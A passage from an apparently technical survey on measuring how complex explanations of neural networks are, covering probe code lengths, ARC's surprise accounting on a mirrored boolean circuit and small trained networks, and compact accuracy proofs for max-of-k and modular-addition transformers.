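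Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) show in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* why the network's answers need checking in every region. They trained a small Llama model on sums of numbers with up to 15 digits. A linear probe recovered the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. After they added an explicit numerical encoding of each number, the probe was right 84.8% of the time. With the encoding, the model got 97.7% of sums right within its training range, but only 26.7% with one or two more digits and 0.1% with three or four more. The last digit had become much easier to decode, but the model still lacked a procedure that worked for longer numbers.

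Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, come closest to varying the size of a table while counting bits. They trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. Each image also contained a watermark from a bank of K random patterns, which a network could use to predict the answer if it had memorized the bank. Increasing K makes this feature more complex, just as adding entries makes a lookup table more complex. They used online codes to estimate how many bits each way of solving the task takes, and predicted that a network will switch to a more complex one only when it has enough data for the savings to outweigh the extra bits. For example, a feature that takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per image is worth using only after 10,000 images. Their networks changed features in the predicted order. A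 probe could also change features as it gets more data, so every region in the nested design should have the same number of examples.

### Whether the network uses the quantity

A short code shows that one family of probes, trained in one way, can easily predict the labels from the activations, but not that the network uses the labeled quantity to produce its answer. To test that, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes as predicted.

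Dalton pushed activations along the direction the probe had found, from the typical value for "no carry" to that for "carry", or the reverse. On 73 sums, these pushes favored the answer with the changed carry no more than pushes of the same size in random directions did. Copying activations from a matched sum with the opposite carry never produced the expected answer in 64 attempts. The probe's direction did not control the carry, though Dalton notes that the carry might still matter to the network if it is spread over several layers or positions.

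*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) reports a similar result for a probe that predicts how difficult a problem will be for a reasoning model. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction changed the probe's output at later layers but not the length of the model's reasoning.

Code length does have some relation to whether a model uses a feature, though. *MultiContrievers* (2024) cites earlier studies in which models tended to rely on misleading features when those features had short codes. But *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) found that methods meant to stop models from relying on a bias made that bias easier to extract from their activations. A short code is therefore a reason to test whether the model uses a feature, but the test still requires an experiment on the activations.

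A tester can also choose labels that record what the network did. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested methods that score how much each word of a prompt contributed to a model's answer. They gave a probe the five highest scores, had it predict whether the model had answered from the supplied text or from memory, and measured the code length in bits with an online code. They chose code length because their other measure, mutual information, does not penalize complexity and overfits easily. The two measures ranked the methods similarly. When the text contradicted what the model had learned, the better methods removed roughly a fifth of the uncertainty about where the answer came from, and two widely used ones removed less than a tenth. For addition, a tester could label each sum with the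 network's actual output, including its mistakes, and check whether the carry that the probe reads helps predict which sums the network gets wrong.

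## Counting the bits in an explanation of a mechanism

Surprise accounting is an attempt to count the bits in an explanation of how a network computes a quantity, whereas a probe measures only how easily someone can read that quantity from the network. The method comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety.

### Total surprise

The surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, which is also the number of bits needed to encode it. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), the formula is

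Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation

The first part counts the facts about the network that the explanation relies on and that could easily have been different. The second part measures how unlikely the behavior still seems to someone who has the explanation. These correspond to L(E) and the residual in a two-part code.

An explanation here only has to make the behavior likely. ARC prefers these best guesses to proofs, and *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) applies them to networks with random weights. They assume every part of the network is random and independent until someone points out a pattern.

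*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) contains an early version of the formula. It scores an explanation π of a phenomenon φ as

log Ẽ(φ, π) − |π|

where Ẽ(φ, π) is the estimated probability of the phenomenon given the explanation and |π| is the explanation's length. The paper calls this exact form unreasonable, because it treats every step as a coincidence when only some of them are. Surprise accounting reverses the sign and tries to count only the coincidences.

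### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. Its top and bottom halves receive the same inputs. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine the results, and one gate combines those. A final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. Any input to a gate may first pass through a NOT gate. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE on every input.

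With no explanation, each of the 2⁸ = 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total is

0 + 256 = 256 bits

This is also the size of a plain lookup table for the circuit.

The first useful observation is that the final gate is an OR. It could have been an AND, so noticing this adds 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, which makes each TRUE less surprising:

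1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits

The NOT gates also follow a pattern when we pair each gate input in the top half with the one in the same place in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one input of each pair has a NOT gate. In later layers, both have one or neither does. There are eight pairs in the first layer, then four, two and one in the later layers, for a total of 15. Each pair could have matched or differed, so the pattern adds 15 bits.

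First-layer pairs are therefore always opposite, with a correlation of −1. We have not yet looked for a pattern in the AND and OR gates, so we treat them as random. When two paired gates have opposite inputs, they output TRUE together half the time if both are ORs, and never if at least one is an AND. Averaged over the four equally likely combinations of gates, they are both TRUE one-eighth of the time, instead of the one-quarter we would expect if they were independent, which gives a correlation of −0.5. The correlation halves in each of the next two layers, to −0.25 and then to −0.125.

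The final OR outputs FALSE only when both its inputs are FALSE, which now has probability 0.25 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.21875. The probability of TRUE is therefore 0.78125, and the total becomes

16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits

Fifteen more bits of explanation have saved only slightly more than 15 bits of surprise. But they make the last observation worthwhile, which is that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and the reverse. There are seven such pairs, so this adds 7 bits. De Morgan's laws state that NOT (a AND b) is the same as (NOT a) OR (NOT b). The bottom half is therefore the exact negation of the top half, and one of the two is always TRUE. Nothing about the behavior remains surprising:

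23 + 0 = 23 bits

Noticing the pattern of AND and OR gates before the pattern of NOT gates would raise the total from 107.25 to 114.25 bits, because the two inputs to the final gate would still look unrelated. A search that kept only steps that lower the total would therefore reject an observation that the full explanation needs.

### The same circuit with more inputs

ARC gives only the eight-input case, but we can derive a general formula from it for any number of inputs n that is a power of two. Each half has n − 1 gates, so there are n − 1 pairs of gates. Each gate has two inputs, which gives 2(n − 1) pairs of gate inputs, plus one pair at the final gate. Adding 1 bit for the final OR gives

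1 + (2n − 1) + (n − 1) = 3n − 1 bits

We can also count the bits needed to specify the whole circuit, which is analogous to listing a network's weights. The circuit has 2n − 1 gates, which take 1 bit each, and twice as many gate inputs, which each take 1 bit to record whether there is a NOT. The total is 6n − 3 bits if we take the tree structure as given.

| Inputs (n) | Lookup table (bits) | Whole circuit (bits) | Final OR only (bits) | Full mirror pattern (bits) |
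|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 2.7 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 21 | 7.6 | 11 |
| 8 | 256 | 45 | 107 | 23 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 93 | about 27,200 | 47 |
| 32 | about 4.3 billion | 189 | about 1.8 billion | 95 |

With two or four inputs, describing only the final OR gives the lowest total, although it leaves the behavior partly unexplained. From eight inputs onward, describing the full pattern gives the lowest total, by a growing margin. That total rises with the logarithm of the number of input combinations, as the number of XOR gates did for parity. However, each row describes a different circuit, so the table shows how the explanation grows across a family of circuits. A test of one network would keep the network fixed and widen its range of inputs.

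A tester can do the same accounting on a sample instead of running all 4.3 billion inputs. Suppose a circuit with 32 inputs outputs TRUE on each of 1,000 random inputs. The total is 1,000 bits with no explanation, about 416 with the final OR and 95 with the mirror pattern. The mirror pattern also implies that the circuit outputs TRUE on every untested input. With fewer than about 227 samples, the final OR alone would have the lower total, so a small sample can favor an explanation that does not determine the outputs on untested inputs.

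### When a lookup table is good enough

ARC accepts a lookup table as an explanation if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. If a network has memorized facts with no pattern, there is no better explanation than the table. For a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, ARC would not expect to do better than treating the output as random. But if a network generalizes, an explanation that uses the way it generalizes may have a lower total surprise than the table.

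*Formalizing the presumption of independence* similarly counts proofs that check every input as explanations, but bad ones. Such a proof has 2ⁿ steps, and each seems to work out by coincidence, so it leaves us as surprised as before.

The rule requires a way to tell whether a better explanation exists. No program can do this in general, but ARC proposes comparing the total with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior. In the example, ARC chose the top half at random, copied it with the necessary negations, and joined the halves with an OR. The mirror pattern accounts for every choice this construction forced, so there is no reason to expect a total below 23 bits. For a trained network, nobody knows the exact amount of optimization, but it cannot exceed the number of bits in the weights.

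### Describing the behavior and describing the mechanism

Ordinary model selection would give a different answer for the same circuit. The data would be the 256 inputs, each paired with TRUE, and the shortest two-part code would be "always TRUE" with no corrections. Even if the hypothesis had to be a circuit, "x₁ OR NOT x₁" would be enough. That circuit takes about 9 bits, with 1 for the gate and 4 for each of its two inputs (3 to choose one of the eight variables and 1 to mark whether it is negated).

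Nine bits is less than 23, but the nine-bit description replaces the circuit with a simpler one that behaves the same way. Surprise accounting keeps the original circuit and explains why it outputs TRUE. The shortest description of a behavior may not describe the mechanism that produces it. For example, "it adds the two numbers" correctly describes what a network does even if the network has stored every sum and does no addition.

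The difference matters when someone changes the circuit. We can predict from the mirror pattern that the output will still always be TRUE if we swap an AND for an OR in the top half and make the opposite swap in the bottom half. We can also predict that the guarantee is lost if we change only one half. If we know only that the original output is always TRUE, we can't tell these changes apart.

### What one bit for an OR gate assumes

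The final OR adds exactly 1 bit because ARC compares the circuit with a reference class, a set of circuits in which each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR and each gate input is equally likely to have a NOT or not. A different class would give a different total. If there were four equally likely types of gate instead of two, the final OR would add 2 bits and so would each of the seven pairs, which would increase the explanation's length from 23 bits to 31. Someone could also object that we need to state which of the 15 gates we are talking about, which would add almost 4 bits.

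None of these changes would make the 256-bit table shorter than the full explanation. But the difference between 107.25 and 107.17 bits is far too small to mean anything outside ARC's reference class.

The reference class can also change the growth curve. The sentence "the bottom half is the negation of the top half" stays the same length for any n, but surprise accounting assigns it 3n − 1 bits because it measures how unlikely the sentence is to be true of a random circuit. If half the circuits in the reference class were mirrored, the observation would add only 1 bit at every n. The tester therefore has to choose the reference class, like the description language, before seeing the circuit.

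When readers raised this objection in 2024, the proposal's author agreed that the choice was somewhat arbitrary and was an obstacle to a formal theory. The author wanted to allow explanations that use other reference classes, or several at once, but said the core issue was unresolved.

Later work on surprise accounting separates three quantities that could each serve as the surprise of an explanation:

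- Description length is the number of bits needed to write the explanation for a fixed estimator, the procedure that turns an explanation into a predicted probability.
- Information gain is how far the explanation moves our probabilities from their default values.
- Computational cost is the amount of work needed to calculate the estimate.

In the circuit, the first two agree. Recording that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit, and it raises the probability of OR from 1/2 to 1, which is also a gain of 1 bit. A pair of gates has four possible combinations, each with a default probability of 1/4. The mirror pattern leaves two, each with probability 1/2, so the gain is again 1 bit.

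The number of bits needed to state an explanation of a neural network can differ from the number of bits of information gained from it. Suppose an explanation states that two neurons' activations are correlated, and both activations follow a bell curve. Recording whether they are correlated takes 1 bit, however strong the correlation is. The average information gained about one activation from knowing the other is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits, where ρ is the correlation. This is about 0.007 bits at ρ = 0.1 and 2.8 bits at ρ = 0.99.

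Counting computation includes work that the other two measures leave out. After we note the pattern of NOT gates, we still have to carry the correlations through the circuit layer by layer. Counting computation also helps detect a trick. An estimator could have a switch that makes it run the circuit on every input, so the explanation would be a single bit, "switch on", and the estimator would do all the work. The amount of computation would show that this is the exhaustive check again.

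### Surprise accounting on trained networks

ARC's *AlgZoo* applies surprise accounting to small recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time and update an internal state. ARC trained them to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The smallest has ten weights, reads two numbers and gets about one in 13,000 random pairs wrong.

Its preference for one position over the other can be written as a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions. ARC's explanation depends on three sets of checks:

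1. The signs of the ten weights, and whether each of four weights is larger than 1 in size, add 14 bits.
2. In four regions, the network is right if a particular coefficient is the larger one, which adds 4 bits.
3. In the other two regions, the coefficients have to be almost equal. They agree to within about one part in 2¹¹, which adds 22 bits.

The total is about 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains about the network's accuracy. The inputs are real numbers, so no finite table could list every pair for comparison. ARC instead compares the total surprise with the number of bits of optimization that selected the network, and claims full understanding when the surprise is no greater. ARC considers 40 bits of optimization plausible because training probably had to make the coefficients in the last two regions nearly equal. Storing the ten weights at 32 bits each would take 320 bits.

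ARC calls this analysis fairly "brute force" because it checks the regions almost one by one. The number of regions grows exponentially with a network's depth, so for a much deeper network the same method would need far more bits than the weights contain. For a network with 32 weights and three inputs, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and believes it more or less fully understands the network.

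ARC has not managed this for a network with 432 weights that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It worked out roughly what five of the network's 16 neurons compute. One tracks the largest number seen so far, leaving out the latest, and others compute similar maximums that each leave out one input. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network that is 99% accurate, but the algorithm was not enough to explain the trained network. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its own design.

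ARC now focuses instead on how accurately it can estimate a network's performance with a given amount of computation. It considers full understanding, as measured by surprise accounting, the harder goal.

### Whether a short explanation always exists

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that a correct explanation can need more parameters than the model it explains. Its example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits, but explaining a particular regularity might require describing a pattern of 250 cells.

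ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* makes the weaker conjecture that when a circuit has a certain very surprising property, the structure behind it can always be written in a string of polynomial length. This means the string's length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The 3n − 1 bits of the mirror pattern would easily meet that standard, but a table of 2ⁿ bits would not.

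A researcher at ARC wrote in 2026 that certain kinds of compression are the best current guess for how to describe structure. One candidate is sophistication, which counts only the bits needed to specify a set in which the object is a typical member. For our circuit, the set would be all mirrored circuits, and specifying it would take 23 of the circuit's 45 bits. Sophistication would leave out the other 22, which specify one circuit within the set, as random detail.

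Limits on computing time complicate this. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, can be described very briefly by the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. But rebuilding the network from that description means repeating all of its training. An explanation might therefore need to be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. The same researcher acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this type.

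## Measuring an explanation by the length of the proof it supports

A good explanation of a network should make the network easier to check. Someone who doesn't know how the network works can be certain of its accuracy only by running it on every input, but someone who understands it can check many inputs at once. Gross and colleagues measure this by converting an explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy, then counting the operations the program needs. Running the network on every input corresponds to using a lookup table.

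### From an explanation to a guarantee

Each proof combines a theorem with a calculation. The theorem concerns a program C that takes a network's weights and outputs a number. It states that for every network M of a given design,

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M

A person proves the theorem once, showing that C never outputs a number higher than a network's accuracy. The calculation is a complete record of running C on one network's weights. If C outputs 0.95, that network is right on at least 95% of inputs. Gross and colleagues use the length of this record as the length of the proof. They don't count the theorem, which they expect to be much shorter.

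Two proofs are always available. The brute-force proof runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most work. The null proof takes no work but shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. An explanation helps if it leads to a proof that guarantees higher accuracy for the same work, or the same accuracy for less work.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, explicitly require the program's output to be a valid lower bound whatever explanation it receives. An explanation that does not fit the weights therefore lowers the guarantee but cannot make it false. This makes a compact proof a demanding test of faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues held the components outside their explanation at average activations, whereas a proof has to allow for the worst-case values.

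### How the maximum-of-four network works

Gross and colleagues tested the method on 151 transformers that output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP, and was trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible ones.

The network gives its answer at the last of the four positions. There the attention head assigns a weight to each number in the sequence, and the weights add up to 1. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 3.4, almost regardless of the last number. In the sequence 12, 40, 5, 38, the number 40 gets about 92% of the weight and 38 gets nearly all the rest.

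The head then copies each number, raising its score as a possible answer in proportion to its weight. For numbers from about 7 upward, this copying favors the number itself over all 63 alternatives, so 40 gets the highest score. Sequences with several numbers just below the maximum are harder. In 40, 39, 39, 39, for example, the number 40 gets only 53% of the weight.

The order of the numbers and a direct path that bypasses the head also affect the scores, but only slightly. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on the attention weights, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%.

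### Checking fewer sequences

The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies, and a weighted average is lowest when all the weight falls on the lowest value. A mixture of smaller numbers should therefore hurt the network's answer no more than the worst of them alone. Suppose the maximum is 40, the last number is 38, and the other two are 12 and 5. If the network is right when the other two are both 12, and also when they are both 5, it should be right on the mixture. Replacing a number also changes the attention weights, so the argument needs some care. Gross and colleagues prove a version that holds for all one-layer transformers of this type.

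It is therefore enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers, namely the maximum, the last number and one other. There are about 87,000 such combinations, each with up to three possible counts of the third number. For each case, the proof assumes the least favorable order. Multiplying the weight matrices in advance keeps the computation per case small.

Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of combinations grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It takes about 2^25 operations, or 34 million, while brute force takes about 2^47, or 140 trillion. The average guarantee is 95.3%.

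### Shorter proofs with weaker guarantees

A proof that takes less than cubic time cannot check every combination of three numbers. One shortcut is to group all the numbers well below the maximum and assume that the head copies whichever is most harmful. If the network would still give the right answer, all the sequences covered by the group count as correct. Otherwise, they all count as errors, including those the network gets right.

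These shortcuts are useful only if they don't loosen the bound too much. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on y. The first part is 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2. The second is about 0 when y = 1 and about 10 when y = 2, and varies by plus or minus 1 with another number z. The sum is never below 9, but adding the minimum of each part gives 0 + (−1) = −1, because the two minima occur at different values of y. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the second part's average for each y into the first part. The first part's minimum is then 10 and the remaining variation is at worst −1, so the bound is 9. Without this step, the guarantee of their main sub-cubic proof falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

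Other proofs simplify the attention scores, which form a 64 × 64 matrix with one entry for each combination of last number and other number. One pattern, in which the score rises with the size of the other number, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. A proof can keep only that pattern and bound the effect of everything else.

| Proof | Operations | Average guarantee |
|---|---|---|
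| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Single attention pattern | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| Single attention pattern, cruder limit on the rest | 2^22 | 28.4% |

Across all 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to give weaker guarantees, even though they used more knowledge of the mechanism. Gross and colleagues explain this as lossy compression, since each simplification leaves out something the network does. But within one kind of proof, guarantees were stronger for networks whose attention came closer to a single pattern, so at a given length, a more faithful explanation gave a stronger guarantee. This trend was clearest for the kind of proof with the cruder limit, where closeness to a single pattern accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

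### How the work grows with the range

For sequences of k numbers, each with v possible values, in a network of width d, the work grows in proportion to these formulas:

- Brute force: v^(k+1) · k · d
- Cubic: v³k²
- Sub-cubic: v²k² + v²d

These curves show how checking time grows. Gross and colleagues also trained 604 more networks on longer sequences and more values, and reused the proofs.

| Length k | Values v | Brute force (operations) | Cubic (operations) | Cubic guarantee | Sub-cubic (operations) | Sub-cubic guarantee |
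|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 2^47 | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| 5 | 64 | 2^54 | 2^26 | 94.1% | 2^22 | 70.5% |
| 10 | 64 | 2^86 | 2^28 | 91.4% | 2^23 | 67.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 2^96 | 2^31 | 88.2% | 2^24 | 62.2% |
| 20 | 64 | 2^148 | 2^29 | 88.4% | 2^24 | 56.1% |

Nobody could run the brute-force proof for sequences of 20, because it would take about 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes.

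Whether the curve looks flat depends on whether we lengthen the sequences or allow more values. As the sequences get longer, the number of inputs grows exponentially, while the cubic proof's work grows only with k², which is proportional to the square of the logarithm of the number of inputs, as we would expect of a general algorithm. If we instead keep k at 4 and allow ten times as many values, the number of sequences grows 10,000-fold, the cubic proof's work about 1,000-fold and the sub-cubic proof's about 100-fold, so the work for both proofs grows more slowly than a table would but is far from flat.

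Some of this growth is unavoidable, because the network has separate weights for each value and a proof has to account for them all. The rest comes from gaps in the explanation. For example, Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to confirm the copying step, so their proofs still require calculating how every value affects the score of every possible answer. A tester should therefore widen each range parameter separately.

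The guarantees also fall as the range widens. Each row describes a different set of networks, so these curves show how well a type of proof scales, not whether any single network keeps working on longer sequences.

### Counting what the proof leaves unexplained

Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding a proof uses by its unexplained dimensionality. This is the number of free parameters still needed to describe the network's behavior in full, assuming the structure described in the proof is correct. If the proof treats part of the network as a black box, every number the box could output counts as a free parameter. For example, a function that assigns two numbers to each of 64 values adds 128 parameters.

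The brute-force proof treats the network as a black box with 64 scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, so its unexplained dimensionality is 64⁵ = 2^30, or about a billion. The cubic proof splits the network into five matrices. The three for attention to values, copying and the direct path have 64 × 64 entries each, and the two for the effects of position have 4 × 64 each. The total is 12,800 entries, consistent with the reported figure of about 2^14. The sub-cubic proof has an unexplained dimensionality of about 2^13, and keeping a single attention pattern reduces this to about 2^12.

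When sequences grow from 4 numbers to 20, the brute-force figure rises from 2^30 to 2^126, while the cubic figure rises only from 12,800 to 14,848. Doubling the number of values roughly quadruples the cubic figure, because the three large matrices each have v² entries.

### Addition modulo 59 as an approximate integral

The maximum-of-four network has no MLP, and MLPs are harder to summarize because their neurons are not linear. *Modular addition without black-boxes* takes on this problem in a network that adds two numbers a and b modulo 59 with 512 neurons. It uses one of the two mechanisms that Zhong and colleagues found, the "pizza" algorithm:

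1. The network represents each number as a point on a circle, at an angle of k times the number, measured in units of 1/59 of a full turn. It does this for several values of k, called frequencies. The network that the paper examines most closely uses 12, 18, 21 and 22.
2. It averages the points for a and b. The average lies along the line at angle k(a + b)/2.
3. The MLP doubles this angle to k(a + b).
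4. Each possible answer c scores higher the closer its own angle, kc, is to k(a + b). The right answer fits every frequency exactly, so it wins.

Zhong and colleagues listed the MLP's outputs but did not explain how the neurons double the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* found that nearly every neuron works mainly with one frequency, k, and has its own offset, φ. Each of these neurons outputs cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ) when this is positive and 0 otherwise, multiplied by a factor that is the same for all neurons of that frequency. The neuron then changes the score of each answer c in proportion to cos(kc + 2φ).

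The offsets are spread around the circle, so adding up the neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per neuron. With infinitely many evenly spread neurons, the sum would become an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full circle, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b modulo 59.

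This account makes it possible to bound the layer's error without running any pairs. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so at a distance x from the point where a neuron samples the curve, the curve differs from the top of that neuron's rectangle by at most 2x. Summing over the rectangles gives a bound that depends only on the offsets and widths, so it holds for every a, b and c. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of neurons. Passing all 3,481 pairs through one of the layer's 512 × 128 weight matrices takes about 228 million multiplications, while reading that matrix once takes about 65,000 steps.

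The limits apply to the nonlinear part of the neurons' output. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 part is a sum of separate contributions from a and b, so a small table describes it exactly. The errors below are for the |x|/2 part, scaled so that assuming this part is always zero gives an error of 1.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
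| Guaranteed limit | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

All four limits are below 1, so the explanation gives some information about every pair, but the limits are 10 to 16 times the actual errors. Much of the difference comes from uneven spacing. With 128 evenly spaced neurons per frequency, the same method would give a limit of about 0.18. In the trained network, the rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. Neighboring gaps and overlaps partly cancel, but the paper reports no efficient way to calculate by how much.

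Of 151 networks with different random starting weights, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. Those 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total, and the actual errors were all below 0.1 for 295 of those frequencies. The median limit for these 295 was 47% of the error from assuming zero.

Even a complete table of the network's scores would have suggested the wrong mechanism, the "clock" algorithm. The scores fit the clock formula with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the pizza formula. The paper attributes the better fit to a second, weaker response in most neurons at twice their main frequency. This second response strengthens the right answer for pairs on which the pizza algorithm alone barely separates it from the wrong ones.

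### Group operations

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each one. Wu and colleagues studied networks that learn other groups, mainly the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network takes two rearrangements, x and y, and must output the single rearrangement with the same effect as combining them. There are 14,400 possible pairs.

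Wu and colleagues found structure that two earlier, conflicting explanations of these networks by other researchers had missed. The score of a possible answer z depends approximately on x⁻¹zy⁻¹ alone, where x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x. This combination leaves every object in place if and only if z is the right answer. In an idealized network that followed this rule exactly, the right answer would outscore the best wrong answer by the same margin on every pair, so one calculation would cover all 14,400 pairs. The program then calculates a bound on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealized ones. If the bound is too small to overturn that margin, the network is right.

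The resulting proof runs three times as fast as brute force and guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone with less work than brute force, which is good evidence that the new explanation is more complete. The other 55% of networks have lower guarantees, perhaps because they work differently or perhaps only because the proof is too crude. A threefold saving on a group of one size is also little evidence of how the work would grow with larger groups.

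### Why small errors ruin short proofs

Every explanation leaves out small effects that look like noise, and a proof has to cover the worst way they could combine. If 100 effects each change a score by 1 in a random direction, the total change is typically around 10. But unless the proof can rule out that all the effects point the same way, it has to allow for a change of 100.

Gross and colleagues tried to simplify the attention scores further. The scores come from multiplying several matrices, and replacing the final product with its strongest pattern causes little error. But when they simplified three of the matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their upper bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee useless. They could avoid this only by multiplying out the matrices, which was the computation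 they were trying to avoid. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small.

Depth makes the problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a tool trained to reconstruct the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. Until then, a person had to write a new proof for each kind of network and task. If ε_l is the limit on the error after layer l, then

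ε_l ≤ K · ε_(l−1) + new error in layer l

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. Suppose that K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01. After ten layers, the limit is about 10, or 1,000 times the error that any one layer adds.

For a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the method gave informative limits within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Much of the error arose because several features affected the same neuron at once, while the proof tracked only the strongest, which supplied on average 30% of the total input from features. Training the crosscoder to concentrate the input raised this share to 60%, and it still reconstructed the activations almost as well. So the choice of features affects how short a proof can be, but nobody has yet made this work for an entire language model.

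### Estimates instead of guarantees

ARC, which supported the work on compact proofs, thinks that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks. It argues that proving the absence of structure is often too hard, even when the conclusion is easy to guess. For example, we can estimate without proof that a tenth of the digits of π are 0 by treating them as random. ARC would also treat a network's leftover effects as random.

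Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, did this for a network that finds the largest of ten different numbers. His estimator roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst:

1. Fix the maximum and the last number, and work out the range of attention scores that the other numbers could get. Summarize the range by ten averages, one for each tenth of the distribution.
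2. Combine these summaries to estimate how much weight the maximum gets, treating quantities as independent when their true relationship is unknown.
3. Estimate the score of every possible answer in the same way, and from these the probability that the network gives to the right one.
4. Average over all possible maximums.

This takes about three seconds and gave an estimate of 0.99992, while the true value, measured on samples, was 0.99990. The cubic proof for sequences of ten guarantees only 91.4% accuracy. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Wu measured the average probability on the right answer for one heavily trained network, while Gross and colleagues measured the share of right answers and allowed repeated numbers.

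Unlike a guarantee, an estimate can also be too high. When Wu added random noise to all the weights, the estimates for 100 noisy networks were on average about 2.5 percentage points above the true values. This error is modest, but overestimates are unsafe for anyone relying on the network.

Once we give up certainty, we can estimate a network's accuracy more simply by sampling. If a network is right on 10,000 random sequences, we can be 99% confident that its accuracy is above 99.95%, without knowing anything about how it works. A quick and accurate estimate is therefore evidence of understanding only if we rule out sampling. ARC rules it out by requiring estimates to be "mechanistic", which roughly means never assuming that a network behaves on unseen inputs as it does on the ones we have tried.

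### Checking time and description length

Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the efficiency of a compact proof can measure the simplicity of the explanation behind it. The time it takes to check a proof is proportional to the proof's length, at least in the formal systems that Gross and colleagues allow. But a proof can be longer or shorter than the explanation behind it.

A very short explanation can leave all the computation to the network, as the one-bit switch does in surprise accounting. The explanation "Run the network on every sequence and count the right answers" stays the same length as the range of inputs widens, but the time needed to check it grows faster than the size of the lookup table.

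The theorem, by contrast, adds nothing to the measured length, even though its argument about weighted averages takes pages of mathematics to write out and is a large part of what we understand about the maximum-of-four network. This is like using a library of definitions without counting its length. The omission is easier to defend here, where one theorem applies to hundreds of networks, than it would be if the theorem applied to only one.

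Checking time also depends on the size of the network. Checking a proof requires reading the weights, so a proof about a model with eight billion weights takes at minimum billions of operations to check, even if the model adds by a very simple rule. The bit count of Gauderis and colleagues does not include checking, so it has no such minimum.

Unexplained dimensionality is closer to a description length. At 32 bits each, the 12,800 numbers in the cubic proof take 409,600 bits, far less than the fair table's 3.9 million. But this is more than the 266,240 bits needed to list the weights themselves, even though the proof is about four million times shorter than brute force. Keeping only one attention pattern leaves about 4,096 numbers, or 131,000 bits, which is less than the list of weights, but the guarantee falls to 67.5%.

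The guarantee should not replace the measured residual, either. A guarantee of 95.3% allows up to about 787,000 wrong answers, and correcting that many could take 9.3 million bits, more than twice the length of the fair table. Correcting the networks' actual errors takes only about 238,000 bits. A tester who calculated the residual from the guarantee would reject an explanation mainly because the proof was loose. Where every input can be run, it is better to measure the residual directly and use the proof to check that the explanation fits the weights.

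## Searching automatically for short descriptions of a network

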